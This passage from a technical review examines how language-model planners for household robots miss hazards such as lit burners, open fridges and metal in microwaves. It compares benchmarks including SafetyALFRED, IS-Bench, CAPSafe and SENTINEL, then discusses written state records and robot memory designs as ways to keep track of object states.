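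Huang and colleagues also show that training can make plans safer without asking the model to report the state of any object. They trained small models on pairs of plans for the same task, one safe and one unsafe, giving most weight to the actions after the plans diverge. After this training, 86% of the plans from Llama 3.1 8B were safe, compared with 77% to 84% after four other kinds of training and 82% to 83% for GPT-4. A habit of switching things off would produce this result. The training might also have improved tracking, but the researchers did not test for that.

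A model's stated confidence is little help in finding these hazards. In a preliminary experiment, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate their confidence in each action. The average confidence was between 85% and 92% for plans that human judges considered unsafe.

### Time limits

Time limits are the clearest case in which poor tracking itself seems to cause the violation. SafeMind includes 750 tasks whose instructions state a safety requirement, such as pouring oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. Because the rule is stated, the model can follow it without recognising the danger, but it still has to keep count of the steps.

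GPT-4o met the requirements in 90% of these tasks on its own, but in only 38% to 83% when used in one of five existing agent designs, depending on the design. When Chen and colleagues separated the requirements by type, every agent did worst on the time limits. They attribute this to errors in counting steps.

The problem was greater in designs that use one module to write a general plan and another to turn it into detailed actions. Suppose the general plan has "switch on the stove" followed immediately by "pour oil into the pan". The second module may turn the pouring into five actions: walk to the cupboard, open it, take the bottle, walk back and pour. The agent now pours the oil five steps after switching on the stove, which breaks the two-step limit, although neither module made an obvious mistake. The agent that did worst, MLDT, divides tasks at three levels.

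These scores depend on GPT-4 as the judge, which had to compare the actions with the time limit and could have miscounted them. Steps are also a poor measure of time. Turning a knob and chopping an onion are one step each, but an empty pan on a lit burner gets much hotter while the onion is being chopped. To know whether the pan is dangerous, a planner would need to track how long each step takes and how fast the pan heats.

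## Hazards missed when the model is given the correct state

Tracking errors do not appear to be the only reason that planners miss hazards. *SafetyALFRED*, the study behind the hazard function *h*(*s*) in the previous section, comes closest to testing planners that receive the true state at every step. Researchers placed hazards in simulated kitchens, wrote out the true state of everything the robot could see, and asked eleven models for the robot's next action. Ten of the eleven still missed more than half of the hazards.

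### Six hazards in a simulated kitchen

The tasks involve moving, stacking, washing, heating or cooling an object in one of 30 kitchens. At each step, the model received the goal, a picture from the robot's point of view and the correct list of actions so far, so its own earlier mistakes could not carry over. In one version, it also received a text list of the visible objects and their condition, such as whether each was open, dirty or hot.

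The researchers used two copies of each model. One acted as a safety judge and only had to say whether the scene contained a hazard and what it was. The other chose the next action and was told to deal with any hazard before continuing the task. The table shows the percentage of hazards that the judge named and the percentage that the other copy dealt with when each had the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's leading model for much of 2025, and Qwen3-VL 32B is an open Chinese model from the same year.

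| Hazard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, named | Gemini 2.5 Pro, dealt with | Qwen3-VL 32B, named | Qwen3-VL 32B, dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse (metal or flammable object in the microwave) | 100.0 | 92.9 | 75.7 | 0.7 |
| Fire (stove burner on) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 71.2 |
| Spoilage (fridge open) | 100.0 | 91.7 | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| Property damage (phone, book or paper towels in the sink) | 85.7 | 35.7 | 60.4 | 1.9 |
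| Unsanitary (object on a dirty floor) | 92.9 | 28.6 | 82.4 | 24.3 |
| Fall or trip (cabinet open) | 76.5 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 4.7 |
| Average | 92.5 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 19.7 |

Appliance misuse shows the widest gap between recognizing a hazard and acting on it. In a typical case, the robot has to heat a cup in a microwave that already contains a spoon. As a safety judge, Qwen identified the danger three times out of four, but as a planner it almost never took the object out. Across all the models, 55% of the wrong actions for this hazard were closing the microwave or switching it on.

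Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on this hazard, but the researchers ran it on only 100 examples because of the cost. Its percentages are consistent with 12 to 17 cases per hazard, so 92.9% is probably 13 out of 14. The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 ER, a Google model for robots, on a larger sample. It named 90.0% of the microwave hazards and dealt with 30.7%.

Supplying the visible state as text did reduce the misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to deal with 67% of all hazards when given only the picture, and 40% when given the text. For Qwen, the figure fell from 90% to 80%.

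On the harmless steps of the same runs, excluding those where the robot only had to walk somewhere, Gemini chose the expected action 86% of the time and Qwen 82%, so the remaining misses do not come from a general inability to plan. However, only one action counts as correct, and the model has to choose it at once, so a planner that would have closed the cabinet a step later gets no credit. This probably understates how well the models handle open doors. It matters less for the microwave, because switching it on with a spoon inside is dangerous immediately.

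### Noticing a hazard only when asked

The judges' scores may overstate how well the models recognise danger. Even with the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard in 87% of the scenes where the researchers had not placed one, and Qwen did so in 57%. To score, a model had to report a hazard and give a description that a program could match to the real one. But a model that reports many hazards has more chances of including the right one.

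Recognition also depends on the prompt. In another version, the researchers gave the judge a long description of the robot's possible actions and an example of a hazard being removed, much like the planner's prompt. Qwen2.5-VL 32B, an older model, named 49% of the microwave hazards with the short prompt and none with the long one. Qwen3-VL 32B dropped less, from 76% to 63%. The planner's longer prompt may therefore explain some of the gap between judging and planning.

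The researchers then added the judge's answer to the planner's prompt to test whether the planner would act if told about the danger. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL 32B, again in percentages and with the text of the visible state.

| Hazard | Named by the judge | Dealt with, planner alone | Dealt with, planner given the judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse | 75.7 | 0.7 | 71.1 |
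| Property damage | 60.4 | 1.9 | 49.1 |
| Fall or trip | 16.0 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Spoilage | 9.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fire | 99.5 | 71.2 | 43.7 |
| Unsanitary | 82.4 | 24.3 | 8.1 |
| Average | 57.2 | 19.7 | 32.5 |

With the judge's help, the planner dealt with nearly as many microwave hazards as the judge named. It had the same description of the kitchen in both conditions and was able to remove the object. Without help, it missed hazards because it did not recognise, while planning, a danger that the same model recognised when asked.

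The judge named the lit burner and the dirty floor as hazards in most cases, yet the planner did worse with the judge's answer than without it. The study does not explain why. The judge's false alarms may have distracted the planner, or the planner may have tried to remove the danger in the wrong way. Across all the models, half of the wrong actions for a lit burner were picking up an unrelated object, and another 22% were switching off something else.

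### Duties before and after a risky step

The order of events also affects which hazards a model misses. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different team than SIMMER, contains 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks. The agent chooses one action at a time. After each action, it sees new pictures of the room and has a list of its past actions, but it normally gets no written description of the state.

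Each risk has a safety condition tied to a particular action. About a quarter must hold before the action. For example, a plate must be clean before the agent puts an apple on it. The rest must be met afterwards. For example, the agent must switch the stove off after switching it on. The simulator checks each condition at the right moment, because checking only the final state would miss the error if the agent wiped the plate after putting the apple on it.

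The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. One only reminded the agent to consider safety, one told it to identify the risks and plan around them, and one stated the safety conditions outright. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model and prompt | Tasks finished | Tasks finished safely | Duties before an action met | Duties after an action met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reminder | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
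| GPT-4o, identifies risks | 53.8 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o, conditions stated | 76.3 | 67.5 | 94.1 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reminder | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, identifies risks | 75.0 | 52.5 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, conditions stated | 66.3 | 58.8 | 100.0 | 89.0 |

With only a reminder, GPT-4o met four in five of the duties that follow an action but one in six of those that come before it. The samples are small. Every task percentage for these two models corresponds to a whole number out of 80, which suggests that the researchers tested the models on about half of the scenarios.

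Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out many of the duties that follow an action from its list of actions. If the list includes switching the stove on but not switching it off, the stove must still be on. A dirty plate is not in the list, so the agent has to see it. In support, they found that a written description of the starting layout helped more with duties before an action than with duties after one. If they are right, the agent does track the stove, but the list makes this very easy.

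An agent could get the same scores by habit, without consulting the list. The duties after an action include switching off burners and taps and closing cabinets and refrigerators. Each of these reverses something the agent did earlier, and written instructions often include such steps, so an agent that always follows "open" with "close" would do well. No comparable routine would lead it to move a bottle of oil away from the stove before lighting the burner. The timing differs too, since the agent can switch the stove off at any later point but has to move the oil before the burner is lit.

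The experiment can't show whether the model reverses its own actions out of habit or by reading the list of past actions. Removing the list would help, because only the habit should persist without it. Another test would be to include a burner that someone else had lit, which neither the list nor the habit would cover.

*SafetyALFRED* includes a test close to that second one. The burner is on from the start, and the robot never uses the stove because it heats the food in the microwave. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched the burner off 29% of the time with only a picture and 100% of the time with the text. Qwen3-VL 32B did so 4% and 71% of the time. So these models can switch off a burner they did not light, but they rarely did so with only the picture.

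Stating the safety conditions had a much larger effect than asking the agent to identify risks. With the conditions stated, GPT-4o met 94% of the duties before an action and finished twice as many tasks safely. Lu and colleagues conclude that agents can follow safety requirements but fail to notice the risks by themselves. The result is good evidence that the agents could carry out the required steps, but weaker evidence about why they had not, because a condition such as "the stains are removed" also reveals that the plate is stained. Stating that condition would help both an agent that had not seen the stains and one that had seen them but thought them harmless.

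### One dangerous action compared with a whole plan

In CAPSafe, Farag and colleagues describe the starting state to the model in text and run two tests. In the first, the model judges whether a single action is safe in each of 1,000 cases, half of which are safe. For example, wiping a stove burner is dangerous only if the burner is hot. In the second, the model writes a plan for each of 243 household tasks, in scenes with 96 objects and 12 possible hazards on average.

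Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the dangerous actions but also rejected 23% of the safe ones. Yet with a plain prompt, only 37% of its plans were free of hazards.

Part of this drop is simple arithmetic, because a plan with 12 hazards gives the model 12 chances to make a mistake. If Gemini caught each hazard with the same reliability as in the single-action test, and its mistakes were independent, the share of safe plans would be

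0.992¹² ≈ 0.91

The table compares this estimate with the actual results for four models. The last column comes from a prompt that included examples of safe plans and general safety guidelines, and had the model check its plan for hazards and revise it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Dangerous actions recognised | Safe plans expected with 12 hazards | Safe plans, plain prompt | Safe plans, full safety prompt |
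|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 91 | 37 | 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 73 | 30 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 64 | 31 | 72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 36 | 28 | 51 |

With the plain prompt, every model did worse than the estimate, and the three strongest did much worse. With the full safety prompt, those three came close to the estimate or exceeded it. The plain prompt does not mention safety, while the single-action test lists the kinds of hazard to consider. So the strongest models seem to miss hazards more because they don't look for them unprompted than because they can't apply their knowledge over a long plan.

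The estimate is rough because not every possible hazard comes up in every plan, a model that misses one dirty plate will probably miss the next, and the guidelines summarise the hazards in the benchmark. The models also had to track the state themselves after the first step, so some unsafe plans may still come from tracking errors. But those errors can't explain most of the shortfall under the plain prompt, because the full safety prompt more than doubled the share of safe plans for the three strongest models without giving them the state at any later step.

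A plan can also be safe because it does very little. With the full prompt, 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's plans were safe and completed the task, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 48% for GPT-5 mini and 31% for Qwen3-32B.

### Results for newer models

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand a safety rule, whether they follow it when planning, and whether the robot then acts safely. Its results include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models from 2026 that newer ones have since replaced. The leading models of December 2026 appear to have no scores on any of these tests.

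To test understanding, the researchers had models translate rules from English into a formal logic. For example, the rule that an oven must eventually go off once it is on becomes

G(oven on → F(oven off))

where G means "at every moment" and F means "at some later moment". GPT-5.5 produced a formula with the right meaning 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 76% of the time. They did better at writing plans that obeyed the rules. When they received the rules and the starting state in writing, 90% of GPT-5.5's plans and 92% of Opus's were safe.

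Withholding the rules made a modest difference in tests on four slightly older models. The share of safe plans fell from 91% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 97% to 83% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 74% to 68% for GPT-5. The models therefore recognised most of these hazards without a rule. Hazards were easier to recognise in this test than in SafetyALFRED because the researchers listed only objects that the task changes or that matter for safety.

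In separate tests where a simulated robot carried out the actions, 67% of runs were safe with GPT-5.5 and 55% with Opus. The tasks and simulator were different, so the drop from the planning results does not measure the effect of execution alone. But some failures clearly happened during execution. In 20 tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle across a bathroom, and GPT-5 completed none of its 100 runs safely. In one run, the program that steers the robot took it past a towel because the program does not account for fire hazards.

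The same tests provide some evidence that knowing the current state does help. In one version, a model wrote all its actions in advance from a text description of the scene. In another, it also received a new picture after every action and then chose the next one. The table shows the percentage of safe runs.

| Model | Short tasks, actions written in advance | Short tasks, new picture each step | Long tasks, actions written in advance | Long tasks, new picture each step |
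|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 10.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4 | 64.8 | 6.2 | 42.5 |

The pictures helped much more on long tasks, as one would expect if models lose track of the state when they plan far ahead. The models became safer without completing fewer tasks. GPT-5 completed about the same share of the long tasks in both versions, but the share it completed safely rose from 4% to 31%. Better state tracking may not explain all of this improvement, because the pictures also show how close objects are to each other, and choosing one action at a time is different from writing them all in advance. In SIMMER, step-by-step updates made latent failures more common.

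*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) suggests that GPT-5 still often finished tasks unsafely. In what appears to be the benchmark's household planning part, GPT-5 completed 66% of the tasks but only 25% without causing a hazard.

### Perception, recognition and action

A model can have the wrong state because it misread the picture, even if it hasn't lost track of anything. Qwen3-VL 32B's safety judge named 7% of the microwave hazards when it had only the picture, compared with 76% when it had the text. Lu and colleagues found that drawing boxes around the visible objects raised the share of risks that agents named before planning by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Having the agents write their own captions did not help, probably because the captions left out the details that made a scene dangerous.

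Better perception explains only part of the text's effect. Qwen's judge named the lit burner in 96% of the pictures, yet its planner rarely switched the burner off until it had the text. For this hazard, the text may have worked mainly as a reminder, stating that the burner was on when the planner had to choose an action. An improvement after researchers supply the true state therefore does not prove that the model had the wrong state before.

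Models can fail to recognise hazards even when that is their only task. Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge the safety of completed runs. It correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed about 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong problem. The models in SafetyALFRED made the opposite error and flagged harmless scenes as dangerous. A second model that checks a plan could therefore miss most of the hazards or raise frequent false alarms, depending on the model and what it is judging.

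A model can recognise a danger and still fail to act safely, as Qwen usually did when its planner received the judge's warning about an object on a dirty floor. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in AGENTSAFE, which tests responses to dangerous instructions rather than kitchen clean-up. Even models with strong perception almost never refused the instructions.

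The SafetyALFRED researchers also sorted 162 errors by hand, which gives a rough idea of how common each kind is.

| Error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge named the hazard, but the planner ignored it | 55 | 34% |
| The model did not see the hazard | 43 | 27% |
| The model named an unrelated or imaginary hazard | 42 | 26% |
| The model saw the object but did not know that it was dangerous | 11 | 7% |
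| The model lost track of its progress | 7 | 4% |
| The answer was in the wrong format | 4 | 2% |

In one of the seven tracking errors, the robot had cooled a potato in the fridge and taken it out. The model then tried to put the potato back instead of closing the door, although the list of past actions showed that it had already been in the fridge. The 4% can't serve as an estimate of how often tracking errors cause missed hazards in ordinary use, because the researchers did most of the tracking for the model by supplying the correct history at every step.

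## Keeping the state in a written record or a robot's memory

A robot in a real kitchen has to work out the state of objects for itself at every step. It can keep the full, growing history of events in the model's input and have the model infer the current state from it each time. Or it can store the current state in a record outside the input and update that record after each step.

### One cycle with the pot and the peas

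Suppose the robot has put the peas in the pot and the water is now hot. One cycle then goes as follows:

1. **Read.** The record lists the pot as full, hot and on the burner, the burner as on, the freezer as open and the peas as in the pot.
2. **Choose.** The goal is hot peas on the table, so the model chooses to carry the pot there.
3. **Act.** The robot moves the pot.
4. **Observe.** The camera shows the pot on the table.
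5. **Update.** The pot's place changes from "burner" to "table", and every other entry stays as it was.

The burner's entry is still "on" because nothing has overwritten it. The model would read that entry at the start of the next cycle, even though the task isn't about the burner. In the boxes experiments, by contrast, models seemed to work out most of a box's contents only once a question named the box. The robot may stop before the next cycle, though, because the peas are now on the table. To benefit from the record, the robot has to read it once more after reaching the goal.

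Temperature is harder to store, because it changes without any step. The robot needs an observation or a clock to keep that entry correct.

### Records that the model updates itself

In *LLM-State* (2023), an early design, a language model picks out the objects that matter, estimates their states, writes a short summary and plans the next actions. It updates the record only when an action fails or the robot finishes the plan, so a long plan that runs smoothly gets only one update, at the end.

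Yoneda, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Statler*, split the work between two copies of a model. One copy, the reader, takes the record and a command and writes code for the robot. The other, the writer, then produces the new record. They first tested the idea on a shell game in which text-davinci-003 had to follow a ball under three cups. The model did best when it wrote down the ball's position after each swap, and this method's lead over the other two grew with the number of swaps. One of those two also had the model write down every position, but only after reading all the swaps.

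They then simulated a robot arm that moves blocks around a table. In one task, blocks are clean or dirty, but the robot can't see which. A clean block becomes dirty when it touches a dirty one, much as raw chicken contaminates a chopping board, and a disinfector cleans any block placed in it. The baseline, Code-as-Policies, writes code from the past commands without storing a state. It completed none of the 20 command sequences, while Statler completed 40%. On commands that depended on earlier events, such as putting all the dirty blocks in a bowl, Statler got 15 of 23 right and the baseline got 1 of 20. The researchers had chosen commands that language models find difficult.

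Statler's remaining mistakes included recording blocks as clean or dirty when nobody had described their condition. It also sometimes marked a block as dirty because another block was on top of it, even if the upper block was clean.

A record can also be a short note about what the robot has done and what comes next. Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added such a note to π0.5, an existing robot control model. Without the note, the robot's planner picked up a radio and went on to put it down without switching it on. With the note, the planner kept track of the pending step. In a simulated six-stage parcel-sorting task, the average share of stages completed rose from 42% to 64%. In a shorter task on a real robot, it rose only from 63% to 66% over 20 trials. These results fit the idea that records help more with longer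 tasks, but one test was simulated and the other used a real robot. The note also can't make the robot's movements more precise, and even with it, the robot pressed the radio's button in only 10% of trials.

### Updates that code checks

In *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026), the model proposes a change to the record and ordinary code decides whether to accept it. At each step, the model receives its instructions, the record and the latest observation. It reasons in writing, then gives an action and a list of entries to change or delete. The code merges a valid list into the record and discards the reasoning, so the model never sees its earlier steps again.

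The main test is a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves, where items arrive, move and leave. The table gives the percentage of events that Gemini 3 Flash handled correctly with four kinds of memory.

| Steps | Full history | Summary and last three steps | Record and full history | Record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
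| 100 | 84 | 87 | 91 | 94 |
| 200 | 74 | 84 | 88 | 94 |

The model scores 10 points higher with the record alone than with the full history at 10 steps, and 20 points higher at 200 steps. Of those 20 points, 14 come from adding the record to the history and six from then removing the history. Cutting the history to the same length as the record left the model with a score of only 18% at 100 steps, so the shorter input does not explain the advantage.

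Removing the history also helped when the world changed without the agent's involvement. After the researchers secretly moved an item and then sent an alert, the agents that could still read their history kept using the old location for five to eight steps, while the agent with only the record corrected itself at once.

The results were more mixed in a simulated software project, where one action can affect many connected items. At 25 steps, the agent with only the record scored 88%, while the agent that also had the history scored 94%. By 100 steps, the agent with only the record was ahead, 78% to 63%.

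The code appears to check only the form of an update. If the robot turns a broken knob and the model writes "burner: off", the entry would pass because it is well formed. Weaker models also lose information when they edit the record. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, scored 42% at 100 steps, and 68% of the errors came from wrongly overwriting or dropping existing entries.

### Updates that a simulator works out

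Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, used a program instead of the language model to update the state. In their system, PDDL-Mind, the model translates a story into a starting state and a list of actions in PDDL. The program goes through the list, applying each action's effects if its preconditions hold and skipping the action if they don't. The model then answers questions from the resulting list of states. The program would get the earlier hat example right because it would skip the impossible instruction.

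The test questions are about what the people in a story believe or want, which often depends on what they have seen. On 600 questions about household activities, GPT-4o scored 61% with ordinary written reasoning, 77% with the translated actions alone, and 88% when it also had the states the program had worked out. Comparing the last two scores gives the cleanest measure of what an exact update adds, because both versions use the same translation. The gain was 11 points here, and nine and five points on two other tests. Yi and colleagues do not report whether the gain grows with the length of the story.

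An exact update still depends on a correct translation. In one story, David opens a kitchen cabinet, but the model had listed the cabinet as a place instead of something that opens. The program therefore skipped the action without warning, and its states did not show that David had looked inside the cabinet. A similar mistake could hide a hazard. If the translation made "switch on the burner" impossible, the program would skip that step and the record would still show the burner as off.

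### Memory in robots that work from pictures

The robot in *MOST* (2026) stores its memory as tokens rather than as a readable list. Its control model compresses the camera images into one token roughly every 0.8 seconds and uses these tokens to choose movements. During training, the model has to predict from each token which part of the task is under way and where each relevant object is, for example on the counter or in the robot's hand. It also has to predict the same things about the future from other tokens. The model stops making these predictions after training, but their effect on the memory remains.

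The two baselines are XR-1, which has no memory, and MOST-Raw, which stores past images but was never required to predict states. In all three tests, storing past images accounts for part of the gain over XR-1.

| Test | XR-1 | MOST-Raw | MOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated kitchen tasks, success | 65.9% | 68.0% | 72.1% |
| Three simulated tasks lasting several minutes, furthest progress | 20.8% | 28.8% | 42.2% |
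| Packing one to three bananas with a real robot, success | 6.7% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The researchers sorted 16 of the kitchen tasks into four groups by length. MOST beat XR-1 in every group, and its lead over MOST-Raw was largest in the two groups with the longest tasks. But MOST fully completed only six of 90 runs of the tasks lasting several minutes. On the real robot, the difference between 36.7% and 43.3% is two trials out of 30.

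On the same 16 tasks, the researchers also varied what the model had to predict. Predicting the state from the current image alone gave a success rate of 56%, slightly below the 58% without any memory. Remembering past images gave 63%, predicting states across those images gave 65%, and adding predictions about the future gave 69%. In this test, predicting object states and task progress added only about two points beyond remembering past images.

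*RoboStream* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a readable memory to existing vision-language models without further training. The system stores each object's position and shape, along with a log of events such as a move, a collision or an object disappearing from view. In eight simulated tasks with blocks, it succeeded 90.5% of the time, against 28.0% for SoFar, an earlier system that plans from the current scene. The two may not have used equally strong models, so a better comparison is RoboStream without the object graph and log, which succeeded 14.5% of the time. The log covers only recent steps, so an older event, such as lighting a burner, could drop out of it.

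### Objects out of sight

Records matter most when the current view doesn't show what to do next. *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (Chung, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces robot tasks in which two moments look identical but call for different actions. In one, the robot puts a bowl into the nearer of two baskets, where it can no longer be seen, and must then move the empty basket to the middle. The RoboStream paper reports a similar test with a real arm, which hid a block under a cup, did several other things and then had to put everything back. The RoboStream system succeeded 88.9% of the time with its largest model and 33.3% with its smallest, while SoFar never succeeded.

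Such cases are common in kitchens, and *EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of them built from videos of people cooking. A program keeps the true state and never shows the agent all of it. The agent sees a picture of the part of the kitchen it is in, plus a text description of what has changed there, and keeps its own record of the rest. Each entry includes where the information came from, how confident the agent is and when it last saw the object. If the agent needs an entry that is too old, it goes back to look.

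Cheng and colleagues scored three agents on success, the share of necessary actions completed, and how closely the final state matched the correct one.

| Agent | Successful tasks | Necessary actions completed | Match with the correct final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans once, without feedback | 43% | 19% | 99% |
| Gets feedback but stores no state | 64% | 53% | 99% |
| Gets feedback and keeps a record | 89% | 73% | 93% |

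The agent that completed a fifth of the necessary actions looks better in the last column than the one that completed three quarters. Cheng and colleagues warn that the match can look high when most facts never change. Suppose a kitchen has 200 recorded facts and cooking the peas changes six of them. A robot that does nothing still matches 194, or 97%. A robot that does everything right except switch off the burner matches 99.5%, so a high match does almost nothing to rule out a single dangerous error.

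The table is hard to interpret. Its match figures probably include unchanged facts, although the formula that Cheng and colleagues give counts only facts that should change, and so would give an idle robot a score of zero. Elsewhere they report a match of 35% for what appears to be the same record-keeping agent, with its other scores identical. The agents may also have faced different tasks, since the first two success rates correspond to 40 and 59 tasks out of 92, but the third corresponds to 42 out of 47.

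On those 47 tasks, which allow a fairer comparison, the success rate was 68% without memory and 89% with it. The benefit was less clear when agents did several tasks in a row in the same kitchen. A record cut picture queries from 8.0 to about 3.5 per task, but there was no statistically significant improvement in success. The researchers suggest that old and irrelevant entries had begun to interfere.

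In one such run, the agent took a kettle from a cupboard and filled it at the sink. Its record listed the kettle at the sink, but the next plan used an older entry and sent the robot back to the cupboard. The action failed, the error message gave the kettle's true location, and the agent recovered.

### How much a record helps with hazards

Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, tested a record on IS-Bench, the household test with safety duties before and after particular actions. Their system has three parts:

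- The record lists objects, their states (such as open or switched on), their relations (such as next to) and tags such as "flammable" or "heat source". After each action, a vision-language model updates only the entries around the objects involved in that action and the next planned one.
- Stored rules describe dangerous combinations. Some apply only when the robot is about to do something, such as putting food on a dusty plate. Others apply for as long as the danger lasts, as with a running tap.
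- Stored skills explain how to remove a danger and when. The system shows the planner a skill only when a rule matches the record.

The planner in the main experiments was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Removing or replacing parts of the system gave these results, in percentages.

| Version | Tasks finished safely | Duties before an action met | Duties after an action met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 18.4 | 17.2 | 46.2 |
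| Record added, no rules or skills | 28.0 | 19.2 | 57.5 |
| Rules shown, but no skills | 28.1 | 35.6 | 55.4 |
| Full system, record rebuilt from each new picture | 40.0 | 45.2 | 72.3 |
| Full system | 48.7 | 46.8 | 89.4 |

The record alone accounts for 9.6 of the 30.3 points gained in safely finished tasks, and the other 20.7 came with the rules and skills. The record helped with duties after an action, such as turning off a tap, but hardly at all with duties before one. A planner can have a record of the plate's state and still not use it until it is told that the plate matters. This agrees with the results of the separate tracking and safety prompts in SIMMER.

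The record may help partly because the model that wrote it, which is four times the planner's size, perceives the scene more accurately. The fourth row helps separate this effect from the benefit of memory. Rebuilding the record from each new picture, which loses whatever is out of view, lowered the score by 8.7 points. Most of the drop was in duties after an action, where the robot has to remember a tap or burner it can no longer see. Rebuilding everything also gave the vision model more chances to misread the scene, so forgetting doesn't explain the whole drop.

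The researchers let the system revise its skills over 60 tasks and tested it on 90 others. The starting skills raised the share of tasks finished safely only from 17.8% to 20.0%, because the planner tended to remove a danger as soon as it arose, for instance by turning off the tap before the cup was full. With the revised skills, the share was 42.2%. The same method raised GPT-4o's share from 35.3% to 66.2% on the full test, but Sima and colleagues did not measure the record's contribution separately for that model.

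### Missing attributes and lasting errors

A record can hold only the kinds of fact that its designer or the model chose to include. The peas table at the beginning has no column for contamination, so a robot using it could put raw chicken on a board and record the chicken's place correctly, but not record that the board was contaminated. Badhe and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If their agent does not identify an observation as important when it first appears, the fact never enters the record, and the agent cannot look it up later because the design discards the history. An agent that keeps its history can still find the line about the chicken, although it may not search for it. MOST has a similar limit because its training labels come from a fixed list of states.

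A wrong entry lasts until something contradicts it. The misplaced kettle stopped the robot at its next step, but a burner wrongly recorded as off would not stop it, so that error could last longer. Under Futuhi and Sturtevant's formula, if the chance of error stays at 1% per step, cutting the chance of correction from 9% to 0.1% raises the share of time that an entry is wrong from 10% to 91%.

Keeping a record therefore doesn't guarantee that it's correct. The agents in Song and Cai's simulators updated theirs after every action and still lost track of the state. Rechecking old entries, as the Ego2World agent does, would make errors more likely to be corrected. But that agent rechecks an object only when its plan needs it, and a plan for serving peas doesn't need the burner once the pot is on the table. To catch hazards, the robot would have to recheck any entry that could be dangerous if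 wrong, whether or not the next step uses it.
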